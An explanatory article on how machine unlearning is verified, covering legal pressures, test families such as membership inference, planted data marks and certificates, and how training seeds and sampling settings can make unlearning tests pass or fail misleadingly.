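# Why tests of machine unlearning can mislead: training randomness, changing data and deliberate evasion

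## What unlearning is and how it is checked

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Deleting the data from storage is a separate and much easier task. Training slightly adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, for each batch of examples, and traces of an example remain in the parameters after its file is deleted. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that someone who can only query the model can often recover these traces.

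The forget set, D_f, is the data the model should unlearn, and the retain set, D_r, is the rest of the training data, D.

The surest way to unlearn is for the provider, the party that holds the model, to discard it and train a new one from scratch on only the retain set D_r. This retrained model is the usual standard of comparison, and researchers call a method exact if it fully meets that standard. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a training procedure A can produce many slightly different models from the same data. An exact method must therefore produce models that follow the same probability distribution as A(D_r), rather than reproduce one particular model.

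Retraining a large language model takes months and millions of dollars, according to IBM's Indonesian-language explainer *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk “melupakan” konten yang tidak diinginkan*. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of unlearning verification by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes a shortcut that is still exact. The provider splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. With 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining on about a twentieth of the data, but a request that affects every shard means retraining every sub-model. The combined model tends to perform worse than a single model.

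Approximate methods start from the existing model and try to bring it close to the one retraining would have produced. Some are rules of thumb. The provider may train the model to do badly on the forget set (gradient ascent), train it further on the retain set in the hope that the forget set's influence fades, or estimate how far the forgotten examples moved the parameters and move them back. Among approximate methods, only certified unlearning comes with a proof, which bounds how far the result can differ from retraining.

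### Who needs proof of removal

The legal pressure comes mainly from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent, with five exceptions, including freedom of expression. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has more than 500 final decisions on this right in its register, more than on any other topic, according to its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Many had trouble deleting ordinary records from back-ups.

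One person's contribution to a neural network is spread across its parameters, so unlike a back-up copy, it has no single location. The French regulator CNIL holds in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that erasure rights apply to any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. It also accepts that providers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person, and that the cost of retraining may be disproportionate.

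Technology firms have argued for output filters, which block certain answers but leave the model unchanged. The UK regulator, the ICO, replied in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that filters "do not actually remove the data from the model", and that developers had sent it no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures. After the Delhi High Court recognised a right to be forgotten in May 2026, experts interviewed in Mishra (2026), *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, said they expected regulators to struggle to tell whether a provider had carried out an erasure request in a model at all.

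Copyright is a second reason to remove data from a model. According to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on pirated books, and a US court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. IBM describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Meta's Llama2-7b. Before the change, the model identified Harry Potter as the main character of J. K. Rowling's novels. Afterwards, it described him as a British actor, writer and director. The new answer is consistent with the model having lost the books, but it is equally consistent with suppression, in which the model's weights still hold the information but the model no longer gives it in the tested form.

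Developers may also want to remove a body of hazardous knowledge, such as how to write malware. Nobody has a complete list of the training documents that taught it to the model, so even choosing the forget set requires judgement.

In all these cases the provider has a reason to do less than it promised, because unlearning takes time and money. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason why a provider might ignore a request.

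### A yes/no answer and two ways to get it wrong

Xue and colleagues write verification as a function of two things, the model after unlearning, w′, and the forget set:

V(w′, D_f) ∈ {0, 1}

The value is 1 if the verifier detects no remaining influence of the forget set and 0 if it detects some. The verifier may be the data's owner, a regulator or an outside auditor.

The function depends on what the verifier can detect, while the person who asked for removal cares whether their data still influences the model. In a false pass, the verifier accepts a model that the data still influences, which harms the person whose data remains in use. In a false fail, the verifier rejects a model that the data no longer influences and so wrongly accuses an honest provider.

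Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) turned this into a standard hypothesis test in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*. The verifier starts by assuming that the provider deleted the data, then looks for evidence against that assumption. The false-fail rate is the Type I error, α, and the false-pass rate is the Type II error, β. The verifier fixes α at a small value and calculates β. With a fixed number of queries, lowering either error rate raises the other.

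This set-up puts the burden of proof on the accuser, so a test too weak to find anything passes every provider. A pass therefore means little until the verifier knows β.

Two arguments also seem too few, because in practice a verdict depends on a threshold, on the questions the verifier asks and usually on a comparison, such as a retrained model or a set of examples the model never saw. Different choices can give different verdicts on the same model, and Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another.

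### Five families of test

The simplest check is accuracy on the forget set. The verifier tests the model on the forgotten examples and treats a sharp drop in accuracy as evidence of removal. This takes only the labelled examples and black-box access, meaning the ability to send the model queries. The evidence is weak because a classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will usually still label it a cat. Xu and colleagues liken unlearning to moving examples from the training set to the test set, and see no direct relationship between accuracy on them and the success of the method. Very low accuracy is also suspicious, because a retrained model would get many of these examples right. The verifier can compare the model with a retrained one, but that requires doing the retraining. A variant, the relearning test, measures how quickly the lost performance returns in a short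 further training run, so the verifier must be able to train the model.

Membership inference uses finer differences in the model's responses to guess whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. In a common version, the verifier trains several stand-in models on similar data, records how they respond to examples inside and outside their training sets, and compares the real model's responses with that record. If the forgotten examples now look like unseen ones, the model passes. Black-box access is often enough, preferably with the model's confidence in each answer. The verifier also needs comparison data that resemble the training data and, as Sommer and colleagues object, computing power close to the provider's. Xue and colleagues rate the accuracy of these tests as unstable. The tests work best on unusual examples, which models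 tend to memorise, and more often miss a failure to forget typical ones.

Data owners can also check unlearning by marking their data before training. In the scheme of Sommer and colleagues, an owner picks four pixels and a label at random, sets those pixels in some of their own images, and gives all of these images the chosen label. A model that trains on them learns to return that label whenever the pattern appears. After asking for deletion, the owner sends new images with the pattern and counts how often the label comes back. When 5% of users marked half their images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the label came back 95.67% of the time if the users' data had stayed in training and 7.75% if it had not. The owner needs only black-box access, provided that the model's operator cannot tell who is asking. But because the mark must be planted before training, the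 test doesn't work for anyone whose data a company scraped years ago. *SMS* (2025) also argues that, after approximate unlearning, the test shows only whether the marked samples are gone, not whether the owner's genuine ones are.

Another approach is to check the work itself by repeating a training record, a log of model states, data batches and update rules. The verifier takes the saved parameters w_{t−1}, applies the update rule g_t to the batch d_t, and checks two conditions:

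‖w_t − g_t(w_{t−1}, d_t)‖ ≤ τ and d_t ∩ D_f = ∅

The first condition is that the repeated step lands within a small distance τ of the saved result, which allows for slight differences between machines running the same calculation. The second is that no batch contains a forgotten example. This method requires more access than any other family of checks: the parameters, the training data and the log, plus storage for the log and computing power to repeat the steps. Xue and colleagues credit the method with high accuracy but note that commercial providers seldom open such material. It is also vulnerable to forging, in which a provider trains on the forget set and presents a record that omits it.

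Certificates replace the search for traces with a proof about the method. Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R a model from a reference procedure that sees only the retain set. The method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. A small ε means that the two are hard to tell apart by any test whatever. Suppose that a test wrongly rejects 5% of the reference models. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, it can reject at most 8.2% of the unlearned ones, since 0.05 × e^0.5 is about 0.082. The verifier cannot read this off a finished model. They need the proof, and some assurance that the provider ran the method as described, usually with access to the parameters. Most of the proofs also assume a convex training problem, one with no separate valleys in which training can get stuck, and deep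 neural networks do not satisfy that. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods with guarantees for other problems.

The same researchers tested claims about ε by training and unlearning many times, each time randomly choosing which batches of data to include and then forget, and trying to guess the choice from the final model. Guessing better than chance gives a lower bound on the true ε. This bound stayed very low for certified methods. For heuristic methods such as gradient ascent, it often exceeded 50 to 60, and an ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is effectively no limit. The test can refute a guarantee but not confirm one, since a low bound may only mean that the guessing was poor. It also requires repeated runs of the provider's own training and unlearning procedures, so an ordinary user could not carry it out.

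*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods for language models and found none that did well on all four counts: forgetting, keeping other abilities, resisting membership inference and giving an auditor a usable signal of deletion. The last two can conflict, because an outsider may be able to use the signal that identifies forgotten examples to an auditor to learn whose data the model once used.

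### An illustration: 30 queries

Invented figures for a planted mark show how the two errors arise. A model sorts images into ten classes, so the marked label comes back 10% of the time by chance. The verifier sends 30 marked images and says "not forgotten" if the label comes back 10 times or more. If each query succeeds with probability r, the probability of exactly k hits follows the binomial formula that Sommer and colleagues use:

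C(30, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(30−k)

Adding up the values of k on the wrong side of the threshold gives the error rates.

| What happened | Hit rate per query | Expected hits | Error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider removed the data | 10% | 3 | False fail (10 or more hits) | about 0.05% |
| Provider kept the data, mark works half the time | 50% | 15 | False pass (9 or fewer hits) | about 2% |
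| Provider kept the data, mark has weakened | 30% | 9 | False pass (9 or fewer hits) | about 59% |

The test looks excellent in the first two rows. But when changed data or further training weakens the mark from 50% to 30%, a provider who kept everything passes more than half the time. The threshold and the false-fail rate stay the same, and the false-fail rate is the only error the verifier fixed in advance.

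More queries would help. With 100 queries and a threshold of 22 hits, the false-fail rate is about 0.03% and the false-pass rate at the weakened 30% is about 3%. But the verifier has to know that the mark has weakened, and if it has faded to 10%, no number of queries will detect it. Sommer and colleagues advise measuring both hit rates close to the time of the deletion request, because later training can overwrite a mark. Their own marks were much stronger than the one in this example, with hit rates of about 94% or more in ordinary training. At those rates, a 30-query test almost never misses the mark.

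The assumed chance rate can also be wrong. In the same experiments, on a dataset of news articles in four classes, the model returned the label 26.49% of the time for users whose data it had never seen. A verifier who assumed 10% and kept the threshold of 10 hits would wrongly reject about a quarter of honest providers.

These calculations assume that the hit rates are known and that the 30 answers are independent, although all the answers come from one trained model. Because training is random, two models trained on the same data may respond differently to the same mark, and asking one model more questions does not average out that difference. The expected rates can also be wrong if they come from a different kind of example than the test uses, or if the model keeps learning. A dishonest provider can also try to pass the test without removing anything.

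## How much random seeds change a test result

Because training is random, a test of unlearning may pass one model and fail another trained the same way on the same data. Software makes its random choices using a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same choices, so researchers can change only the seed and measure how much chance affects a result.

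### Where chance enters

Training starts with random numbers as the network's parameters. The software then shuffles the examples, so chance decides which share a batch and which come late in training. Image models usually also train on randomly altered copies of each picture, a technique called data augmentation. For *Deep Unlearn*, a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) shifted CIFAR-10 pictures by a few pixels and mirrored them half the time.

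Hardware introduces variation that seeds don't control. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so a different order of addition can change the last digits. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, seeded every random number generator in their software but did not force the processor to use repeatable routines, so two of their models with the same seed could still differ slightly.

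Most unlearning methods then make random choices of their own, for instance when they add noise or reshuffle the data. In experiments, researchers usually draw the forget set at random too. A language model also normally picks each piece of its answer at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it can answer the same question in different ways.

The training seed fixes the random choices in training, and the unlearning seed fixes those in unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues criticise a common practice in which researchers train one model, run the unlearning method on it three, five or ten times with different unlearning seeds, and report the average. They run a deterministic method, which makes no random choices, only once.

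The obvious reason to start every unlearning run from the same trained model is to save computing time. In one set of experiments, training a small image classifier took roughly 1,000 seconds on average, while the standard versions of the unlearning methods took between 3 and 25 seconds. Using the same starting point also looks like good experimental control, but ten runs from one model only show how the method behaves on that model.

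### One trained model or many

Suppose a researcher trains I models with different training seeds and runs the unlearning method J times on each. The average of all I × J results has the variance

var = (1/I) · (σ²train + σ²unlearn / J)

Here σ²unlearn is the variance among unlearning runs that start from the same model, averaged over models. σ²train is the variance between trained models that remains after the unlearning noise has averaged out. Adding trained models shrinks both terms, but adding unlearning runs per model shrinks only the σ²unlearn term, because runs from the same model share that model's peculiarities.

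The intraclass correlation gives the share of the variance that comes from training:

ICC = σ²train / (σ²train + σ²unlearn)

If it is 0, one trained model is enough and the researcher need only repeat the unlearning. If it is 1, a second unlearning run adds nothing. This is the case for any truly deterministic method whose results vary at all.

Random seeds considerably changed the test results for UNSIR, a method that learns a noise pattern to damage a model's ability to recognise an unwanted class of pictures, then repairs the model's performance on the other classes. Lanyon and colleagues measured forget accuracy, which here is the share of test pictures from the forgotten class that the model still labels correctly. Randomness in training contributed a variance of 38.6 squared percentage points, and randomness in unlearning contributed 22.9.

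With one trained model and ten unlearning runs, the variance of the average is 38.6 + 22.9/10, or about 40.9, so the standard error (its square root) is about 6.4 points. With ten trained models and one unlearning run on each, the variance is (38.6 + 22.9)/10, or 6.15, and the standard error is about 2.5 points. A paper could describe either design as "ten runs". Even an unlimited number of unlearning runs on one model would leave a standard error of about 6.2 points.

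The usual error bars would also understate the uncertainty. A researcher who looks only at the ten runs from one model would find a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, divide it by the square root of ten and report a standard error of 1.5. The true uncertainty about the method is four times as large.

These are averages over ten combinations of dataset and forgotten class. The standard deviation of the training variance across the combinations is 48.2, which is larger than the average. Depending on the combination, the training seed matters far more or far less than the example suggests.

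A regulator usually has to judge one model. Seed variance does not make a measurement on that model wrong, but it can make evidence from other models misleading. For example, a provider may defend its choice of method with published results, or a verifier may set a pass mark from models it trained itself. If a method's results differ by several points from one trained model to the next, the method can do well in the published test and badly on the provider's model without anyone having cheated.

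### Which methods depend on the seed

In their main experiments, Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a modest-sized standard image-recognition network, from scratch with 75 training seeds. They ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model, which gives 750 unlearned models for each forgotten class.

Each of the three tasks had five choices of class to forget. The first was to forget a whole class of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The second was to forget a whole class of CIFAR-20, which sorts the same pictures into 20 broad classes. The third was to forget one narrow class within a broad class.

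Random Labels trains the model on the pictures it should forget, but with wrong labels. Bad Teacher trains it to imitate an untrained network on those pictures. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set, and its variant LFSSD rescales this comparison within each layer.

The table gives standard deviations, in percentage points, for the two whole-class tasks. Each is the square root of an average variance. Retain accuracy is accuracy on test pictures from the remaining classes.

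| Method | Forget accuracy, training seeds | Forget accuracy, unlearning seeds | Retain accuracy, training seeds | Retain accuracy, unlearning seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
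| LFSSD, corrected code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Seeds hardly affect the results for Random Labels and the corrected LFSSD here, probably because forget accuracy can reach a floor of zero in this task. A method that stops the model from ever predicting the forgotten label scores zero whatever model it started from.

The narrow-class task has no such floor, because a model that has never seen a picture of a baby may still classify it correctly as people. On this task, the forget accuracy of the corrected LFSSD had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across training seeds. For Random Labels, it was 2.7 points across training seeds and 6.6 across unlearning seeds. Random Labels had an intraclass correlation of only 0.18, so repeated unlearning runs are well worth doing here. Seed sensitivity therefore depends on both the method and the task, and researchers cannot rely on a single figure for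 each method.

SSD appears twice because Lanyon and colleagues found a fault in its published code. The method scores each parameter's importance by averaging its squared gradient over all examples. The gradient measures how strongly the error changes when the parameter changes. The code instead averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring, so positive and negative gradients partly cancelled. If two examples in the same batch have gradients of 3 and −1, the correct score is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, but the code gives 1.

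The scores were therefore biased, and they also depended on which examples shared a batch. The batches changed with the unlearning seed, so a supposedly deterministic method gave different results from run to run. Researchers who ran it only once because they believed it was deterministic could not have noticed the variation.

The correction removed all variation across unlearning seeds and made LFSSD's retain accuracy much steadier. But it raised the standard deviation of SSD's forget accuracy across training seeds from 0.3 to 21.3 points. Lanyon and colleagues kept the settings chosen for the faulty code and advise retuning them, so part of that variation may come from settings that don't suit the corrected code.

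The effect also appeared outside image classification. In one experiment, ten clients jointly trained a search-ranking model, three of them sent sabotaged updates, and unlearning had to remove the damage. Results varied much more across ten training seeds with one unlearning run each than across ten unlearning runs from one training seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with five seeds on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, and then used unlearning to remove some of the biographies. With gradient ascent, the forgetting scores for individual seeds covered nearly the full range of possible values. Part of that spread may come from the score itself, because it is a p-value, and when two samples come from the same distribution, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But the models' general usefulness score, which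 is not a p-value, also varied widely between seeds.

Unlearning for longer can also increase the differences between seeds. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the confidence intervals across four seeds were narrow for the first few unlearning steps, then widened steadily.

### Dividing a computing budget

Training costs more than unlearning, so the best design is not always one run on each of as many models as possible. Let c_train be the cost of training one model and c_unlearn the cost of one unlearning run, including the measurement of the result. Lanyon and colleagues give this rule for the number of unlearning runs per model, rounded up:

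J = √[ (σ²unlearn / σ²train) · (c_train / c_unlearn) ]

The rest of the budget goes toward training as many models as possible. A deterministic method needs only one run per model. Using the whole budget on a single trained model makes sense only if σ²train is zero.

For UNSIR, training took about 995 seconds, unlearning 25 and the measurement 180. With the average variances above, the formula gives J = 1.7, which rounds to two runs per model. In 12,000 seconds, one can train eight models with two runs each, for a standard error of about 2.5 points. Ten models with one run each also fit in that time and give about the same standard error. Training only one model would leave time for 53 unlearning runs, but the standard error would be 6.2 points. The exact value of J makes little difference as long as there are several trained models.

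Lanyon and colleagues calculate that, averaged over classes, a 95% confidence interval two points wide for UNSIR's forget accuracy requires 184 trained models with three runs each. At the computing times above, this would take about 82 hours for a network that trains in 15 minutes. An interval half a point wide requires 2,941 models. Retain accuracy varies much less, so four models are enough for a half-point interval.

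The rule requires estimates of both variances, so a researcher must run a pilot experiment first. The interval calculation also assumes roughly bell-shaped errors, a poor assumption when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, as forget accuracy often is. For such cases, the paper recommends statistical corrections designed for proportions.

Lanyon and colleagues argue that training with multiple seeds is feasible for language models too, because training their Llama model on TOFU took only about ten minutes. But those ten minutes cover only the last stage, which adds the invented biographies to a model that its developer had already trained on a vast body of text. Their models all share the random choices made in that earlier stage. For data from the original training, dozens of fresh runs of a large model would be prohibitively expensive, so the seed variance remains unknown.

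### Chance in the retrained models

Retrained models also vary with the seed, though Lanyon and colleagues found that the accuracy of retrained models usually varied less than that of unlearned models. Averages can be steady even when the results for individual examples are unreliable. Cadet and colleagues tested 18 unlearning methods on five image datasets and two kinds of network, starting each time from ten models trained with different seeds. A method's performance could vary from seed to seed even when the settings and data were identical.

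In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a simple membership inference test used a model's error on each picture to guess whether the picture came from the forget set or from a test set of unseen pictures. The retrained models had seen neither set, so the test should have been right about half the time, and overall it was. But it correctly identified the same 10% of the forget set on all ten seeds.

One person in ten could receive ten consistent reports that their photograph was still in a model that had never contained it. If every guess were an independent coin toss, that would happen to about one person in a thousand, though the share of pictures that landed in the forget set on at least five seeds, between 60% and 65%, is about what coin tosses would give. For some pictures, more seeds would only confirm the wrong answer, probably because the picture is unusually easy or hard for any model. To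 avoid such false fails, the verifier has to compare each picture's result with results from retrained models rather than use one general threshold.

The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition also had to decide how many models to train. More than 1,100 teams competed to make an age-guessing model forget some of the faces it had trained on. To score an entry, the organisers compared many unlearned models with many retrained ones and estimated, for each forgotten face, the ε from the definition of certified unlearning. To save computing, they produced all 512 unlearned models for an entry from a single trained model.

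Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) later compared this shortcut with more careful designs in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* and found that it underrated the most deterministic of the leading methods. That method adds no noise of its own, so when every run starts from one model, its results probably cover too little of the range that retrained models cover.

The careful design trained 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models afresh for each of 20 repetitions, about 41,000 training runs in all. A version that used less compute trained 1,024 of each once and repeated only the unlearning. Its scores were similar, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. So a tester can reuse trained models across repetitions, provided there are many models.

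That is still about 2,000 training runs to check a method meant to avoid retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that one thorough evaluation might be enough for many later removals. This would require strong evidence that the method's performance carries over to new forget sets and new data, and their results on a second dataset were mixed.

Tests that compare the inner workings of models can be even more fragile. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) examines the activations in a network's last layer before its output, a list of numbers that represents each record. Its measure M2 takes the average similarity between the unlearned model's and a retrained model's representations of forgotten records, then subtracts the median similarity for retained records. Zero means that the forgotten records match as well as the retained ones, and a negative value suggests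 that some influence remains.

The original and retrained models started from the same initial weights, because M2 is meaningful only if they do. The main experiments also used the full training set at every step, so there was no batch order to vary. Across ten tabular datasets and ten training seeds, M2 was negative for all four unlearning methods at all three forget set sizes, and significantly so in 10 of the 12 cases. On average, all four methods had passed a membership inference test.

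Cosma and Finke then repeated the experiment with mini-batches of 128 records, which is closer to how developers normally train networks. M2 changed sign for three of the four methods, with values between +0.005 and +0.006, and all three reversals were significant in a simple test. For the fourth method, M2 was no longer distinguishable from zero. They explain that batch order now introduced random differences between the original and the retrained model, which undermined the baseline for the comparison.

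Switching the baseline from the median to the mean changed the results in a similar way, even without mini-batches. Only 3 of the 12 results stayed significant, and 5 changed sign. The original effects were tiny, at most 0.005 on a scale where 1 means identical.

A second measure, M4, needs no retrained model. It ranks how close each forgotten record lies to its nearest retained neighbour, compared with how close retained records lie to one another. The expected value after successful removal is 0.50. With mini-batches, M4 stayed slightly higher for all four methods, between 0.519 and 0.538. This stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retrained models in the main experiments had similar M4 values on each dataset. A value above 0.50 can reflect the shape of the data even when nothing remains of the forgotten records.

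The random choice of forget set mattered too. For sets of 12 records or fewer, the standard deviation of M2 across random draws was as high as 0.0048, about as large as the biggest average effect in the main experiments. For sets of 1,000 records or more, it was at most 0.0007. One person's erasure request usually covers few records, so M2 is usually noisiest for these requests. The experiments used only one unlearning seed per trained model, so the effect of that seed on the four main methods is unknown.

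### Random answers from a language model

Most tests of unlearning in language models use greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always choosing the most probable next piece of text. This makes the result repeatable, but it checks only one of the many answers the model could give. Chat services generally sample at random instead, so their users can also get the other answers.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested the Llama 2 model from which Microsoft researchers had tried to remove the Harry Potter books. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the correct keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have lost the information, but when they sampled repeatedly, correct answers appeared.

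The researchers calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. If none of n sampled answers leaks, the 95% confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 answers and 0.3% for 1,024. For 38% of the Harry Potter questions, the limit was above 10%.

This is a limit, not a measured leak rate. A model can sometimes produce a keyword by luck, and the experiment had no retrained model for comparison, so it cannot separate lucky answers from remembered ones. It does show that greedy decoding can lead to a false pass, since the same model gave different results on the same questions without it.

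Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, made the number of attempts part of the measurement. Their score, leak@k, is the expected value of the worst of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

Each S rates one answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak). If each answer has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers is about 72%. The estimate uses 200 sampled answers per question and averages over all possible groups of k, which is less noisy than drawing just k answers. If 2 of the 200 leak, the estimate for k = 10 is about 9.8%.

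On TOFU, a model unlearned with the common method NPO (negative preference optimisation) had a leak@1 of 0.206 and a leak@128 of 0.745. But a model retrained without the forgotten biographies scored 0.169 and 0.622 on the same measures. It had never seen the answers, so it must have produced them by chance, which happens when there are only a few plausible answers and the model gets enough attempts.

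The same happened with a news article about a Polish bus route to Hel that was to be renumbered from 666 to 669. When asked the question 64 times, a model retrained without the article also came up with 669. A verifier who demanded no leaks in 128 attempts would reject nearly every honest provider.

The verifier therefore has to give the unlearned and retrained models the same number of attempts and measure the difference. For NPO the gap was 0.037 with one answer and 0.123 with 128, so repeated sampling made the remaining influence easier to detect. Other methods ended up below the retrained model. One of them, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed, repeatedly adds leaked answers to the forget set, and it reached only 0.041 at 128 attempts. They count this as success, and for hazardous knowledge it may be. For an erasure request, the standard is the retrained model, and avoiding the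 right answer far more often than that model does is also a departure from the standard.

Sampling settings also affect measured leakage. Top-p limits the model to the most probable candidates, up to a given share of the total probability, and temperature controls how evenly it chooses among them. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues drew, even at a high temperature. With top-p at 1.0, which allows every candidate, leakage rose steeply as they drew more answers. They attribute the rise to the first revealing word, which greedy decoding never picks. Once sampling picks it, the model assigns high probability to the rest of the answer.

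Greedy tests still have some use for comparing methods. In almost all of these experiments, greedy decoding and sampling ranked the methods in the same order, even though greedy decoding understated how much each one leaked.

As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues proposed training the model to give less varied answers to questions about the forgotten material. In the later TOFU comparison, NPO with this addition had a leak@128 of 0.764, slightly worse than NPO alone. Some standard tests now include repeated sampling, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses it as one way to recover supposedly removed knowledge.

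## Why there is no single retrained model to compare with

Retrained models vary with the seed, so an unlearned model "behaves like a retrained model" if its behavior is typical of the models that retraining could produce. A verifier who compares one unlearned model with one retrained model will always find some difference. It is hard to tell whether that difference is larger than the difference between two retrained models.

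The differences between retrained models can be large. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, trained classifiers to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 and then had them forget the airplanes. ResNet-18 networks retrained without airplanes still labelled 46% of the forgotten airplanes correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over five seeds. A verifier who used only one of these networks as a reference might expect 30% or 60%. When the researchers trained only a small final part on top of a fixed, pretrained image model, the standard deviation fell to 1.4 points, presumably because these models shared most of their parameters.

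Accuracy is a crude comparison, since two models can get the same pictures right with very different confidence. The researchers therefore also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models P and Q give to each possible label y:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly. If a retrained model gives a picture a 90% chance of being a vehicle and an unlearned model gives it 80%, the divergence is about 0.037.

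Two retrained models with the fixed image model were on average 0.010 apart on the forgotten airplanes, a distance Dine and Furon call the noise floor. The original model, which had trained on the airplanes, was 5.0 away from a retrained one. The closest unlearned model was 0.48 away, about a tenth of the original model's distance but still about 48 times the noise floor.

### How many queries tell two models apart

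The divergence also sets a minimum on the number of queries a verifier needs. Suppose that a black box contains either a particular retrained model or a particular unlearned one, and that the verifier sees only the label it returns for each picture. The verifier wants to be wrong with probability at most α in both cases. Then the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ (1 − 2α) · ln( (1 − α)/α ) / D

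where D is the average divergence per query. Independent queries each add their own divergence, so N queries supply N · D in total. The verdict depends only on the answers, and no way of processing answers can create more divergence than they contain. The numerator is the divergence that a verdict with error rate α requires.

| Average divergence per query | Example | Minimum queries, 5% error | Minimum queries, 0.1% error |
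|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Original model, forgotten airplanes | 1 | 2 |
| 0.48 | Closest unlearned model, forgotten airplanes | 6 | 15 |
| 0.1 | | 27 | 69 |
| 0.05 | | 53 | 138 |
| 0.010 | Two retrained models, forgotten airplanes | 265 | 690 |

The formula gives the minimum number of queries, so a real test may need more. Small erasure requests are hard to check because they allow few queries. If someone asks a provider to forget 20 photographs and the divergence is 0.1 per photograph, the total divergence is 2, and no test based on the labels can get both error rates below about 8%.

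The last row of the table needs careful interpretation when a verifier can make unlimited queries. Two honestly retrained models also differ, so with enough queries the verifier could tell them apart too. Distinguishing a model from one retrained model therefore provides little evidence about whether unlearning worked. The verifier has to test whether the model can be distinguished from retrained models in general.

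Dine and Furon caution that their formula uses an average over the forget set, so a few examples may stay easy to identify while the average looks safe. It also assumes that the verifier sees only labels, which is the least favourable case for verification. Someone who sees the model's probabilities learns more from each query.

### What ε and δ limit

Certified unlearning replaces the average with a worst case: no group of possible models may be more than e^ε times as likely under unlearning as under the reference procedure, plus δ, or the other way round. Triantafillou and colleagues turn this into a limit on a tester's two error rates. Let a be the share of retrained models that the test wrongly flags as unlearned and b the share of unlearned models that it misses. For every possible test,

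a + e^ε · b ≥ 1 − δ and b + e^ε · a ≥ 1 − δ

When ε and δ are both 0, a and b add up to at least 1, so no test can do better than a coin toss. As ε grows, the protection disappears quickly. The table shows how many unlearned models the best possible test could flag if it wrongly flags 5% of retrained ones and δ is negligible.

| ε | Largest share of unlearned models that a test could flag |
|---|---|
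| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |

A certificate with ε = 3 is therefore compatible with a test that separates the two groups almost perfectly.

The other number, δ, allows for rare exceptions. With δ = 0.01, a procedure could leave the model untouched in one run out of a hundred and the certificate would still hold, so certificate providers aim for a very small δ.

A single procedure can satisfy the definition with many pairs of ε and δ, because a larger δ allows a smaller ε. Suppose that retrained models reveal a name in 10% of runs and unlearned models do so in 30%. If this is the only difference, the procedure satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3 (ε of about 1.1) and δ = 0, or with e^ε = 2 (ε of about 0.7) and δ = 0.1, because 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. Statisticians call the smallest δ for a given ε the hockey-stick divergence. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*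 (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) introduces a test that estimates it from samples. The paper also compares tests based on other divergences and finds that none is consistently the best, because each is sensitive to different kinds of difference.

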